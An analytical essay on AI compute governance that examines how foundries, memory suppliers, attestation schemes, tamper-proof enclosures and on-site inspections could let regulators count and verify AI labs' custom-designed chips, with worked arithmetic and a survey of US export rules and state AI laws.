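A foundry can count chips well. Suppose a lab orders 1,000 wafers for a chip of 800 square millimetres, about the size of an H100. Some 65 of these fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, and if 80 per cent of them work, the lab gets:

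1,000 × 65 × 0.8 = 52,000 chips

If each chip were as fast as an H100, the chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about 23 days at peak speed. At the 40 per cent of peak that DeepSeek-V3's training reached, they would need about 56 days. The foundry could therefore warn a regulator, months before the finished chips shipped, that the lab would soon be able to cross the threshold.

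But the foundry couldn't tell whether the lab ever did the training. The lab might use the same 52,000 chips only to answer users' requests, and the wafer order would be identical. A chip's workload depends on software that the owner loads months after the foundry ships the silicon. The foundry may not even know how fast the chip is. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design files, and it is also difficult to judge performance from those files.

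Memory makers could supply an independent check on how many custom chips a lab has. If each chip needed eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the memory makers had shipped the lab 400,000 stacks, the lab could have assembled at most 50,000 working accelerators. To hide part of an order, a lab would have to deceive several companies in different countries.

Memory is also the best place to stop production, because it is scarce and nearly all of it goes into AI. The United States has restricted exports of it since December 2024, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Advanced packaging would work almost as well, since very few firms offer it on a large scale.

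Design software is the weakest chokepoint. The December 2024 rule also clarified how export law applies to the software keys that unlock design tools, so the government could order a supplier to withhold the keys. That would delay a lab's next chip but would not affect a design it had already sent to the foundry.

Design partners know the most about custom chips. Broadcom's engineers have to understand a chip's architecture to make it manufacturable, and they may know a lab's plans for its next generation. But Broadcom plans to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease chips, so its incentives are a problem, as Nvidia's are.

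A government could also influence who gets scarce foundry capacity. A January 2026 US rule allowed case-by-case licences for some chip exports (Federal Register, 2026). One condition was that the sales didn't harm US interests by using up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips. The rule treats foundry capacity as a strategic resource, but so far the United States has used this idea against China and not to slow or steer its own labs.

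### The foundry rule

The most developed rule on foundries is the US foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, which responded to a type of fraud that export licences had failed to stop. In 2023 and 2024, Huawei used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain millions of logic dies from TSMC for its Ascend AI chips, according to the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

At the time, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. A dishonest customer could order a die just under the limit and then pay a packaging firm to build it into something more powerful. The new rule relies on facts that a foundry can check for itself or learn from the packaging firm:

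1. The foundry looks at the manufacturing process. If the chip is a logic chip at 16 nanometres or below, the foundry must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip and needs an export licence.
2. The presumption falls away if the designer is on a government list of approved designers.
3. It also falls away if the designer is "authorised". This is a temporary status for companies with headquarters in Taiwan or certain other trusted places and no Chinese parent. The foundry must report each such customer to BIS every quarter, with the names and quantities of the chips it bought.
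4. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging firm can vouch that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip. The limit is around 30 to 40 billion, depending on the memory and the year, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. An H100 has 80 billion.

#### Whether it is in force

The foundry rule's legal status was unclear for a year and a half. The rule depended on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, according to a document that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, and the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. John Moolenaar wrote to BIS in the summer of 2026 that, on one reading, TSMC could now send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. He added that many companies seemed to be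 following the foundry rule anyway. BIS also acted as though the rule was in force when it extended one of the rule's deadlines in April 2026.

The worry about subsidiaries of Chinese companies included custom chips, because a company that couldn't buy Nvidia's chips might have been able to order its own from the factory that makes them. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that these subsidiaries need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Two senators, Jim Banks and Andy Kim, then asked BIS to deal directly with Chinese subsidiaries that order custom chips from foundries such as TSMC, the Miami Herald reported.

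The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster explains. It also removed some of the ways round the presumption for designers that are based, or have parent companies, in countries subject to a licence requirement. TSMC could previously measure the computing power of certain Chinese customers' designs and clear them itself, but those customers now need a licence unless an exception applies.

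TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on two people familiar with the matter. Chinese designers can generally still order chips on TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if the chips use neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. TSMC is also looking more closely at customers' parent companies, shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes. A foundry can evidently apply a demanding rule within days when the government's instructions are clear.

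#### Who is on the list

The original list of approved designers has 33 companies. It includes Nvidia and AMD, but also Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, along with the design partners Broadcom and Marvell. The Straits Times reports that the list contains no mainland Chinese firms.

OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of approved chip designers in January 2025, when neither had a chip ready to manufacture, though BIS may have added them since. Broadcom's approval might be enough for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, depending on which company BIS regards as the designer. If OpenAI needs its own approval, it has until 31 December 2026 to apply, the deadline that BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) sets for unlisted designers in trusted countries. After that, only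 designers that have applied keep their temporary status, and only for 180 days.

BIS approval could become a useful point of control over labs' own chips. When BIS reviews an applicant, it considers the applicant's record on export controls, whether a site inspection is needed, how well the applicant can guard against the misuse of computing resources, and anything else it finds relevant. In principle, BIS could ask a lab to show that its chip supported attestation or location checks. But it put Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft on the first list without any such public condition. A designer that BIS turns down can also still apply for ordinary licences.

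The reporting duty is poorly suited to monitoring frontier AI. A foundry must send BIS quarterly figures on a small chip start-up with temporary status, but not on Google or Amazon, because approved designers are exempt. BIS has said it may impose reporting on approved designers that raise national-security or foreign-policy concerns. Requiring reports on every large designer's chips would be a modest addition to a system that foundries already run, but its purpose would differ from the rule's original one, which was to catch front companies.

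### A second foundry, private factories and Chinese chips

If Anthropic has its chip made by Samsung, as unconfirmed reports suggest, TSMC will no longer see every major American AI chip. Concentration would barely change, though. If TSMC had the whole market and lost a tenth of it to Samsung, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would fall from 10,000 to:

90² + 10² = 8,200

That equals about 1.2 equal-sized firms, and both foundries already follow the American rules. The Financial Times reported that Samsung, like TSMC, suspended some shipments to Chinese customers in November. Samsung may lose more orders because of the rule. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes South Korean concern that the United States has sharply reduced the fast track for chips handled by approved packaging firms. Foundries used that fast track for designers in third countries.

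Samsung makes logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, and is also an approved packaging firm. If it did all three jobs for one lab, oversight would weaken because a regulator could no longer compare TSMC's count of dies with a separate company's count of memory stacks.

If an AI company made chips in its own factory, regulators could no longer learn from an outside foundry how many it produced. Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that the company might have to build a giant chip factory. Such a factory would take years to build and be very hard to hide. Its owner would still need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, and would have to buy high-bandwidth memory unless it learned to make that too. A regulator could find out how many machines the factory had and estimate its maximum output, but would have to trust the owner for the actual number of chips.

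Chinese chips are a larger gap. When a Chinese foundry makes a chip for a Chinese designer, TSMC has no record of the order, and the United States can restrict only the tools and materials that the foundry imports. Epoch AI found no evidence of significant sales of Huawei's AI chips abroad, so it assigns all of them to customers in China. American rules on vendors or cloud companies would therefore have little effect on these chips.

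The November rule sharpens this trade-off. It should reduce the number of powerful chips that Chinese companies can get. But a source told Reuters that some Chinese designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, and if any of them move to a Chinese foundry, TSMC will no longer have records of their new orders. CNAS warned in 2024 that broad controls encourage foreign firms to remove American suppliers from their supply chains, which erodes the leverage that the controls rely on. A government that mainly wants to slow China down may accept these losses, but one that hopes for a treaty would be giving up records that inspectors could later use.

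### Regulating the developers directly

Only a few very large companies can afford to design their own chips, and most of those competing at the frontier of AI are American. A government that knows who they are could regulate them directly.

Several US states have begun to regulate AI developers directly, through laws that apply whichever chips a developer uses. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's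 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The federal government has acted more forcefully. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The department needed no help from a chip vendor, cloud company or foundry, which is strong evidence that leverage over a frontier developer does not depend on who designs its chips.

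The legal basis for another such order is less certain. BIS held for years that letting foreigners use software on an American server without downloading it is not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains. Most customers use Claude this way. The November rule also deleted the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights, which removes one possible basis for a similar order.

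Direct regulation also has weaknesses that chip records are best suited to cover. It reaches only developers that the government knows about, and it relies heavily on what they disclose. Under SB 53, for example, the developer itself counts the operations used in training. The June order removed models that Anthropic had already finished training, whereas a foundry's records could have shown months earlier that a lab was about to receive enough chips to train a larger model.

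The two approaches would work better together. If the audit rules allowed it, an auditor in Illinois could ask Broadcom how many chips it had delivered to a lab and compare the answer with the lab's own records. Suppose Broadcom had delivered 52,000 chips as fast as an H100 and the lab could account for the work of only 40,000. At peak speed, the other 12,000 could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the European Union's threshold, in about ten days. The auditor would know to ask what those 12,000 chips had done, but would have to rely on evidence from chips that the lab had designed itself.

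## Who can vouch for a chip whose designer is also its user

Suppose a lab designs its own accelerator and runs 10,000 of them in its own building. The lab writes and signs the firmware and supplies the reference values a verifier checks it against. A regulator sends one chip a random number and gets back a signed report. The signature is valid, the certificates lead back to the lab's root certificate, and every measurement matches its reference value.

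The regulator knows that the report is new, because it chose the random number, and it can check the signature itself. It has to trust the lab for everything else, starting with the certificate. The certificate is meant to show that the signing key is inside a real chip, but a lab that can certify a chip's key can also certify a key it made on a laptop. Gloria Z points out that whoever can certify keys can produce valid reports of any measurements without having the chip. The lab could therefore use the laptop to report approved firmware while its chips ran something else.

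Even if the key is in a real chip, the lab designed the circuits that measure the firmware, and the chip could measure one program and run another. If the measurement is accurate, a match with the reference values shows only that the firmware is the version the lab said it would be, and the regulator still has to find out what that version does.

The same report is worth more when another company made the chip. This table shows whom the regulator has to trust in each case, assuming that all three chips support attestation:

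| What the regulator relies on | Nvidia GPU in the lab's building | Cloud company's own chip, rented to the lab | Lab's own chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the chip's key | Nvidia | Cloud company | Lab |
| Circuits that measure the firmware | Nvidia | Cloud company | Lab |
| Firmware and reference values | Nvidia | Cloud company | Lab |
| Physical care of the chip | Lab | Cloud company | Lab |

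To fake a report from an Nvidia GPU, the lab would need Nvidia's help, a stolen key or a successful physical attack. If the lab rents the chip, it can't attempt the physical attack. But the cloud company then does all four jobs, so the regulator depends entirely on a supplier that may also have invested in the lab, as Amazon has in Anthropic. When Google runs Gemini on its own TPUs, the cloud company and the lab are the same firm, so the last column applies again.

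### The case for owning every layer

A lab that designs its own chip can show a regulator the firmware's source code, remove features from it or add a meter, all without asking anyone. Nvidia's customers can't do this because its firmware is closed. A lab with its own chip could therefore choose to make itself easier to check than any of them.

Apple has gone furthest in this direction. Its Private Cloud Compute system, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple designed the chips, wrote the operating system, certified the keys and ran the data centres, so it was in the same position as the lab with 10,000 chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how outsiders can check the servers anyway:

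1. Before sealing a server, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys.
2. Apple enters the measurements of all the software its servers run in a public log. Nobody can remove or change an entry without leaving evidence.
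3. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, along with tools for researchers who want to examine it.
4. The user's device encrypts each request so that only certain servers can read it. It chooses only servers that have valid certificates and can attest to running software in the log.

The last step is what makes the log constrain Apple. To run secret software on users' requests, Apple would have to enter the software in the log, where researchers would eventually see it, or change the iPhone to skip the check, which researchers could also discover. Apple could still certify a fake server, because the log records software, not machines. The outside observer makes that harder, and an independent auditor has also examined Apple's controls over how it prepares servers for use. These measures don't let outsiders inspect the chip's circuits, so users still have to trust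 Apple's silicon.

A regulator that copied this system would need a shorter deadline for publishing the software. DeepSeek-V3's full training would have taken about 57 days on its cluster, so under a 90-day limit the regulator might not see a lab's code until training had finished.

In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, on servers with Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system. For any component that could leak users' data, it also requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor can't fake the attestation alone. Apple still approves all the software, and it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reports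 that Apple's own servers will keep running alongside Google's.

The Google version weakens the argument for owning every layer. Using several companies' hardware gave Apple a check that it can't provide alone on servers built around its own chips. Both versions are open to inspection because Apple controls the software and is willing to publish it. A lab could also control the software it runs on Nvidia's GPUs, except for Nvidia's own firmware and drivers.

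### What the AI chip designers offer

Google's closest equivalent is Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a chain of checks. The user's device connects to a front-end server, which runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. That server passes the request through other servers, each of which checks the next, until the request reaches the TPUs.

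Google's servers, rather than the user's device, check a TPU directly. They compare evidence that starts from Google's Titan chip with what Google calls "internal reference values", so at the end of the chain Google is vouching for its own accelerator to its own servers.

Google lets outside auditors examine the programs and their source code, and the security company NCC Group reviewed the first release. Google also publishes hashes of the programs in a ledger, but other researchers can learn less from these hashes than from the software Apple publishes. Google said in November 2025 that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

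A newer chip, the TPU 8tx, will bring more of this to paying customers. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as a system for "secure and confidential inference", aimed at governments and regulated companies, and lists it as coming soon. Google paired it with AMD host processors rather than its own Axion ones. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests this is probably because Google's audited confidential software runs only on x86, the type of processor that Intel and AMD make. The choice gives customers a second company's root of trust in the same server.

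Google has also begun to let customers install TPUs in their own data centres, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). For those customers, Google is a vendor like Nvidia. An attestation from a TPU in a bank's data centre would be backed by a company other than the chip's user. If Google were running Gemini on the TPU, it would be both the user and the company backing the same attestation.

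Amazon's main offering here is Nitro, the security hardware in its cloud servers. A customer can run a program in a Nitro enclave, an isolated part of a server, and get an attestation that Amazon is running exactly that program. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, presenting Nitro's security as a reason to run Nvidia chips on Amazon's cloud. Similar attestation for Trainium could help a regulator check Anthropic, because Amazon would be the one vouching, but it would help much less with checking the models Amazon trains itself.

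Microsoft rents out confidential virtual machines on its Azure cloud. Such machines usually rely on Intel's or AMD's root of trust, which covers the host processor, so an attached Maia accelerator would need its own attestation. OpenAI called in 2024 for accelerators that could prove their identity cryptographically. Now that it has designed Jalapeño, it could supply this feature itself.

### Private answers and unreported training

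These systems are built to show users that nobody else can read their data. A regulator wants to know what all of a company's chips have been doing, but a privacy system covers only the servers the company chooses to include.

Strong privacy can remove records that an overseer might want. Apple's servers delete each request after answering it, have no general logging, and can release only measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. A running total of operations could be one of these measurements, since it would reveal very little about any user. Gloria Z suggests something similar, in which attested software records how much computing each job uses and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident log.

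She also identifies a serious gap in this approach. An attestation from a confidential virtual machine covers only that machine, and the software that divides up the server could start a second one beside it for undeclared work. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and it hides 1 per cent of their capacity. To reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it would need:

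10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.01) = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days

Apple's design avoids much of this problem because its attestation covers all the code on a server. On Google's machines, Apple extends its publication rules to the host software. A regulator's checks would need to cover just as much of the software.

Settings can create a smaller version of the gap when options and variables that affect a program's behaviour are missing from its measurement. The security company Trail of Bits heavily emphasized weaknesses of this sort in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system.

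### Who else could vouch for the chip

Several remedies would reduce how much a regulator has to take on trust. They differ in what they assume and in how soon a regulator could use them:

| Remedy | What it assumes | Works on different chips? | Readiness | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open root of trust | The factory built the published design | Yes, but only new ones | In some products | Whoever holds the keys can control what the owner runs |
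| Keys certified by an outsider | The outsider is honest and guards its own keys | Yes, if they have a root of trust | Related services on sale | The outsider could impersonate or disable chips |
| Independent verifier | The chip's evidence is true | Only if it can read their reports | On sale | It learns who is running what, and when |
| Security module around the chip | Nobody can open the enclosure undetected | Yes, with adaptation | Early prototype | Compulsory updates could impose intrusive rules |
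| Network and memory checks | Inspectors know about every connection | Largely | Small research tests | Traffic patterns can reveal secrets |
| Physical inspection | Inspectors can enter the site and recognise tampering | Yes | Possible now | Inspectors could steal trade secrets |

A root of trust is a small part of a chip, so a designer can publish its design without exposing the circuits that make the chip fast. OpenTitan and Caliptra produce open designs for it. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia started Caliptra in 2022, so makers of custom chips and makers of ordinary GPUs already know it well. Commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use open designs of this kind. The designs are free, so a lab would pay mainly to fit one into its chip and test it.

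An open design would let experts check how a chip measures its firmware. They would still have to confirm that the factory built what the designer published, which is difficult because outsiders can see little of how chips are made. Even with an open root of trust in every chip, a lab could still certify a key kept somewhere else, such as on a laptop.

The foundry or packaging firm could fix that. When it tests the finished chips, each chip could generate a secret key and reveal only the matching public key, which the firm would sign. If 52,000 chips passed, there would be 52,000 certificates, and a lab would need an extra one to pass off a laptop as another chip. Manufacturers test chips anyway, so the extra cost per chip should be small. But the firm would have to protect a very valuable signing key for years. Gloria Z also mentions using a physically unclonable function, which derives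 a chip's key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy.

A second certifier would make forgery harder. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, and the two risks were independent, the chance that both were compromised would be:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The risks aren't independent if one government can give orders to both companies. Gloria Z therefore thinks an international treaty probably couldn't rely only on hardware vendors from a single country. Foreign buyers would have another reason to worry, because a certifier can revoke a chip's certificate. If cloud services or other chips wouldn't work with a revoked chip, the certifier would in effect have a kill switch, which Nvidia says its GPUs don't contain.

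Independent verifiers are easier to arrange because they need no new hardware. InfoQ reports that DigiCert, best known for issuing website certificates, provides attestation for Google's cloud that doesn't depend on Google's checks. *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) lists Intel's verification service as generally available for another of Google's confidential products. A service like these could stop a lab from reporting a failed check as a pass. But if the lab certified the keys and wrote the reference values, the verifier would also approve a well-made forgery. Independent verifiers would therefore help little without an outside check on the keys and firmware.

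### A guard around the accelerator

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious design, called flexHEG, that would leave the lab's accelerator unchanged and control all data entering or leaving it. The accelerator and all its memory go inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. This secure processor reads the incoming and outgoing data and can block or encrypt it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

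With this design, a regulator doesn't have to trust the lab's own root of trust. The secure processor is open source and could be the same on every type of accelerator. It could enforce a limit on the size of a training run, or prove a fact about the run without revealing the code. The lab's engineers would still have to connect it to the chip and explain the commands passing through, which is easier if they design the connection from the start.

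Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work, but unsure how secure it would be and how much it would slow the chip down. They expected the research to take several years. A prototype then under development was meant to cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, so the enclosure, secure processor and other parts would cost less than $2,500. These figures aren't a reliable guide to the price of a finished product, because the prototype wasn't meant to resist attack by a determined state.

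The harder question is who would control the secure processor. Petrie and colleagues propose that it should accept new firmware only if a quorum of authorised parties signs it. They also suggest that it could stop the chip unless the owner installs an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Suppose seven governments hold signing keys and five must sign each update. No four of them could impose a rule on the chips, but any three could stop every chip within three months by refusing to sign.

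They propose letting owners return at any time to a permanently approved set of basic rules, which might only limit how many chips can work together. That would protect an owner from both a blocked update and an oppressive one. But the owner could also escape any stricter rule by accepting small clusters. That limit would cripple a frontier lab but hardly affect a company that runs small models.

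The design compares well with ordinary telemetry on privacy. The secure processor enforces rules locally, never contacts a regulator without the owner's permission, and could work in a data centre with no internet connection. But it can also switch off a chip, which is what foreign buyers fear, and a chip company would find such a chip hard to sell abroad unless buyers' own governments had a share of the signatures.

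### Checks that don't rely on the chip's word

Measurements taken outside the chip don't depend on who holds its keys. Power meters can detect many training runs, but an operator could still hide a lot of work from them. Network checks could reduce that amount. In a scheme Gloria Z describes, all encrypted traffic leaving a data centre passes through a gateway, and the operator records its jobs in a form it can't change later. An auditor then picks packets at random, and the operator has to show which recorded job produced each one and repeat the calculation.

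If the auditor repeats 1 per cent of the work, the data centre needs about 1 per cent more computing. Custom chips make this check harder, because different types of chip round numbers slightly differently, and the lab may own every chip of the type it uses. The auditor would have to accept small differences or run the check on the lab's own hardware, perhaps on chips taken at random from the foundry's deliveries. Researchers have so far tried schemes like this only with small models on ordinary processors.

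An auditor can also test what is in a chip's memory. It asks for a quick calculation that uses the parameters of the declared model. A chip that holds a 70-gigabyte model and reads 3.35 terabytes per second needs about 21 milliseconds to go through all of it. If the operator had removed the model to make room for another job, and had to fetch it over a link carrying 50 gigabytes per second, the chip would need:

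70 GB ÷ 50 GB/s = 1.4 seconds

That is 67 times as long, so the auditor needs only a rough estimate of the chip's speed. The test works even if the lab designed every circuit, because no signing key can make the data arrive sooner. However, it doesn't show that the chip's remaining memory and arithmetic units are idle. Frequent tests would also interrupt service.

All these checks miss equipment that inspectors don't know about, so someone has to visit. Inspectors can count racks, trace cables and look for broken seals on any type of hardware. To find out whether a lab has altered its chips, they can open a random sample. If 5 per cent of the chips were altered and the inspectors examined 59, the chance of missing them all would be:

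0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.05

That number barely depends on whether the lab owns 10,000 chips or a million. Opening a chip destroys it, but 59 chips at the B200's manufacturing cost of about $6,400 each would cost less than $400,000. Examining the 208 billion transistors in each chip would cost far more. An open root of trust would help because inspectors could concentrate on one small area and compare it with the published design. They would also see less of the lab's proprietary circuitry, which partly answers the objection about trade secrets.

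### Building the checks into a new chip

A lab that designs its own chip can add an open root of trust or an operation meter before tape-out. After that, it has to wait for the next generation or put a separate module around the chip. Google added its Titanium security architecture to TPUs in the sixth generation, so earlier TPUs don't have it.

The circuits needn't cost much. If they added 2 per cent to a $500 million design budget, and the lab made 80,000 chips, the cost would be:

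$10 million ÷ 80,000 = $125 per chip

Lost speed could cost more than the extra circuits. Training on Nvidia's B200s slowed by 10 to 13 per cent in confidential mode, and a 10 per cent loss across 80,000 chips is equivalent to losing 8,000 of them. At $6,400 each, those chips would cost about $51 million to make, five times as much as the circuits. Co-design would help most with lost speed, because a lab that designs its own chip can fit the encryption hardware and its training code to each other.

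Labs have a commercial reason to do some of this for inference, since governments and companies want private AI services. Gloria Z hopes this demand will fund tools that auditors can reuse. For training, no outside customer is asking for proof. A lab does want to protect its model from theft, but it can do that with keys it controls, so it probably wouldn't let anyone else certify them without a legal requirement or a government contract.

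OpenAI's second chip is already well under way, so adding new security circuits is more realistic in its third. Anthropic is at an earlier stage and could include them in its first chip.

Old chips would then take years to shrink to a small share of the world's computing power. Suppose every accelerator sold from late 2028 had the new circuits, and the world's total computing power kept tripling each year, as in Epoch AI's illustration. If nobody retired any old chips, their share would fall to a third after one year, a ninth after two and about 4 per cent after three, in late 2031. If the total only doubled each year, they would still make up an eighth by then.

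Even a small share of the world's chips can do a lot of computing. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1 per cent of those could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about six days at peak speed. Nobody can add circuits to chips that have already been made, so a regulator that wants to account for them will need sales records, outside measurements and inspectors.
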